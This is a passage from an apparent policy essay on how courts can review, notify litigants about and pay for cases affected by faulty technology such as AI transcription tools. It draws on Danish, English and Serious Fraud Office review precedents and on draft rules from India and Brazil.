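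A special task force then reviewed the convictions, starting with those of people sentenced to prison or deportation. Its staff asked whether the phone data could have affected the outcome, ordered a technical examination if so, and weighed all the evidence before deciding whether to seek a new hearing. An independent group made up of a judge, a professor, two defence lawyers and a former police chief supervised the work. The group's final report is *Afrapportering* (Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, 2021).

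| Review | Fault | Cases checked | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, phone data | Lost rows, wrong mast positions and other errors | About 5,000 convictions | Nearly 14 months from the task force's creation | None reopened |
| England and Wales, divorce form | The form's calculator failed to deduct some debts | 36,527 | Five weeks | 3,638 contained a wrong total |
| UK Serious Fraud Office | Possible gaps in a system for searching digital evidence | 63 of 66 convictions | About a year | No conviction in doubt so far |

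The figures for the divorce form come from a minister's statement to Parliament, *Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), and the Serious Fraud Office's come from *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (Luxton). The English court staff were much faster because they only had to see whether a total was wrong, while the Danish reviewers also had to decide whether an error mattered.

In all three incidents, more faults emerged after the first. Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version* reports that similar errors turned up in a sister form after the English review. The Serious Fraud Office found a different problem in November 2025 that may affect about 20 cases. A court should therefore keep its list of affected files after a review ends, in case it needs to check them again.

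The Danish result is reassuring, but less so than it appears, because the reviewers belonged to the police and the prosecution service, which had won these convictions. If they would have recognised every wrong outcome, finding none in 5,000 cases means that the true rate is probably below 0.06%. The independent group itself examined just over 150 cases, and finding none in a sample of that size rules out only rates above about 2%. Rigsadvokaten, the Danish chief prosecutor, later put the number of cases with phone data at about 12,700. In February 2021 the justice ministry decided not to extend the review beyond the prioritised groups. A ministerial letter published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, questions whether checking the rest systematically would be worth the resources.

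The 2,000 transcripts would be cheaper to check if the court had kept the audio. Suppose it runs the recordings through a second tool and finds differences that change the meaning in 200 hearings. Staff spend half an hour per hearing listening to the marked passages, and a lawyer spends three hours on each of the 60 cases in which a difference affects a disputed point. That takes 280 hours and costs $28,000 at $100 an hour. Listening to all 3,000 hours of audio and spending three hours reading each file would cost $900,000. Both tools might miss the same quiet word, so staff should also listen to a random sample of the recordings.

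### Which litigants the court tells

Staff in the English divorce review flagged 1,403 live cases to the courts so that the error would not affect the final orders, and were to write to all parties in the 2,235 closed cases. According to Vara, the letter apologised, explained the error and set out what people could do. The Serious Fraud Office says it contacted every defendant it could.

Under the disclosure rule in India's draft, the tenant would learn that a tool had transcribed her hearing, but neither the draft nor Brazil's resolution obliges the court to tell her that the tool had failed. Because most errors change nothing and a letter may frighten people or reopen old quarrels, the court has reason to sort the cases before telling everyone. The 60 tenants and landlords whose disputed facts had changed should get a letter with the corrected passage and access to the recording, since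 a mere warning of a possible error would leave them to find out for themselves whether it mattered. For the remaining cases, a public notice is probably enough, provided people can ask for a check.

### Which decisions can change

India's draft has a grievance procedure, but only for harm from a banned use of AI. Someone whose bail depended on a forbidden risk score could apply to the court that used it. Because transcription is a permitted use, the tenant could apply only if she persuaded the court that the tool was opaque enough to fall under the ban on unexplainable systems. She would keep her ordinary legal remedies, such as an appeal, but their deadlines may have passed before anyone noticed the missing word. The draft lets High Courts write wider rules for grievances about AI, and they could use this power to start the time limit when the court tells the litigant about the fault. Brazil's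 resolution makes the ability to contest AI results a principle but creates no special way to reopen a case.

England shows how such a route might look. People affected by the faulty divorce form could apply on a special form, without a court fee, to change or cancel their order. For the sister form, HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Notice of application to vary or set aside a financial remedy* is for people who say the error "materially or significantly" affected their order. Some such test is necessary because the other side has relied on the ruling too. If the landlord has let the flat to another family, a new hearing can't easily restore the tenant's home, and money may be the only realistic remedy. But the test is hard to meet for someone who can't know how the judge used one sentence of testimony. Once the court has shown that the tool changed a disputed fact, it would be fairer to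 make the landlord show that the ruling would have been the same without the error.

There seems to be no public example of a court reopening decisions because an AI tool supplied by the court went wrong. The known cases involve errors in individual rulings. Besides the Esquel judgment, an Argentine law firm's note, Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*, describes how an appeal court in Azul annulled a family court's decision on fees because nobody could find the sources it cited. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel also mentions an American federal judge who had to replace a ruling that cited nonexistent precedents. Appeal judges can spot a chatbot's stray line or a missing source, but a word missing from a transcript leaves no such trace, so the lack of examples may only mean that courts have not looked.

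### Who pays

Litigants bear the lawyers' fees and lost time unless someone else compensates them. Waiving the court fee, as England did, covers only a small part of this.

The indemnity that India's draft demands from vendors helps only if the court is liable to someone, so the contract should also list the costs of identifying the affected cases, writing to the parties and holding new hearings, which arise before anyone sues. The vendor could still point to the officer's certificate and argue that the court had accepted the transcript as accurate. The draft makes this argument easier because it places accountability for AI-assisted decisions solely on the officer who makes them. That officer, who had perhaps ten minutes per transcript, can't pay for 2,000 checks. A vendor whose liability is capped at a year's fees might cover the $28,000 review but not the $900,000 one.

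Of the three, only the state can pay before anyone has settled who was at fault. In Denmark it paid at least part of the bill. The justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) asked parliament's finance committee to approve a transfer of 0.3 million kroner in 2020 for a scheme linked to the review, apparently for lawyers' fees. The cost of police and prosecutors' time must have been far higher.

If each court pays for its own reviews, it can save money by not looking hard for errors. Paying for reviews from a national fund would weaken that incentive. Vendors might then take less care, so the fund should recover its costs from the vendor whenever the tool is at fault, even if an officer signed the transcript.
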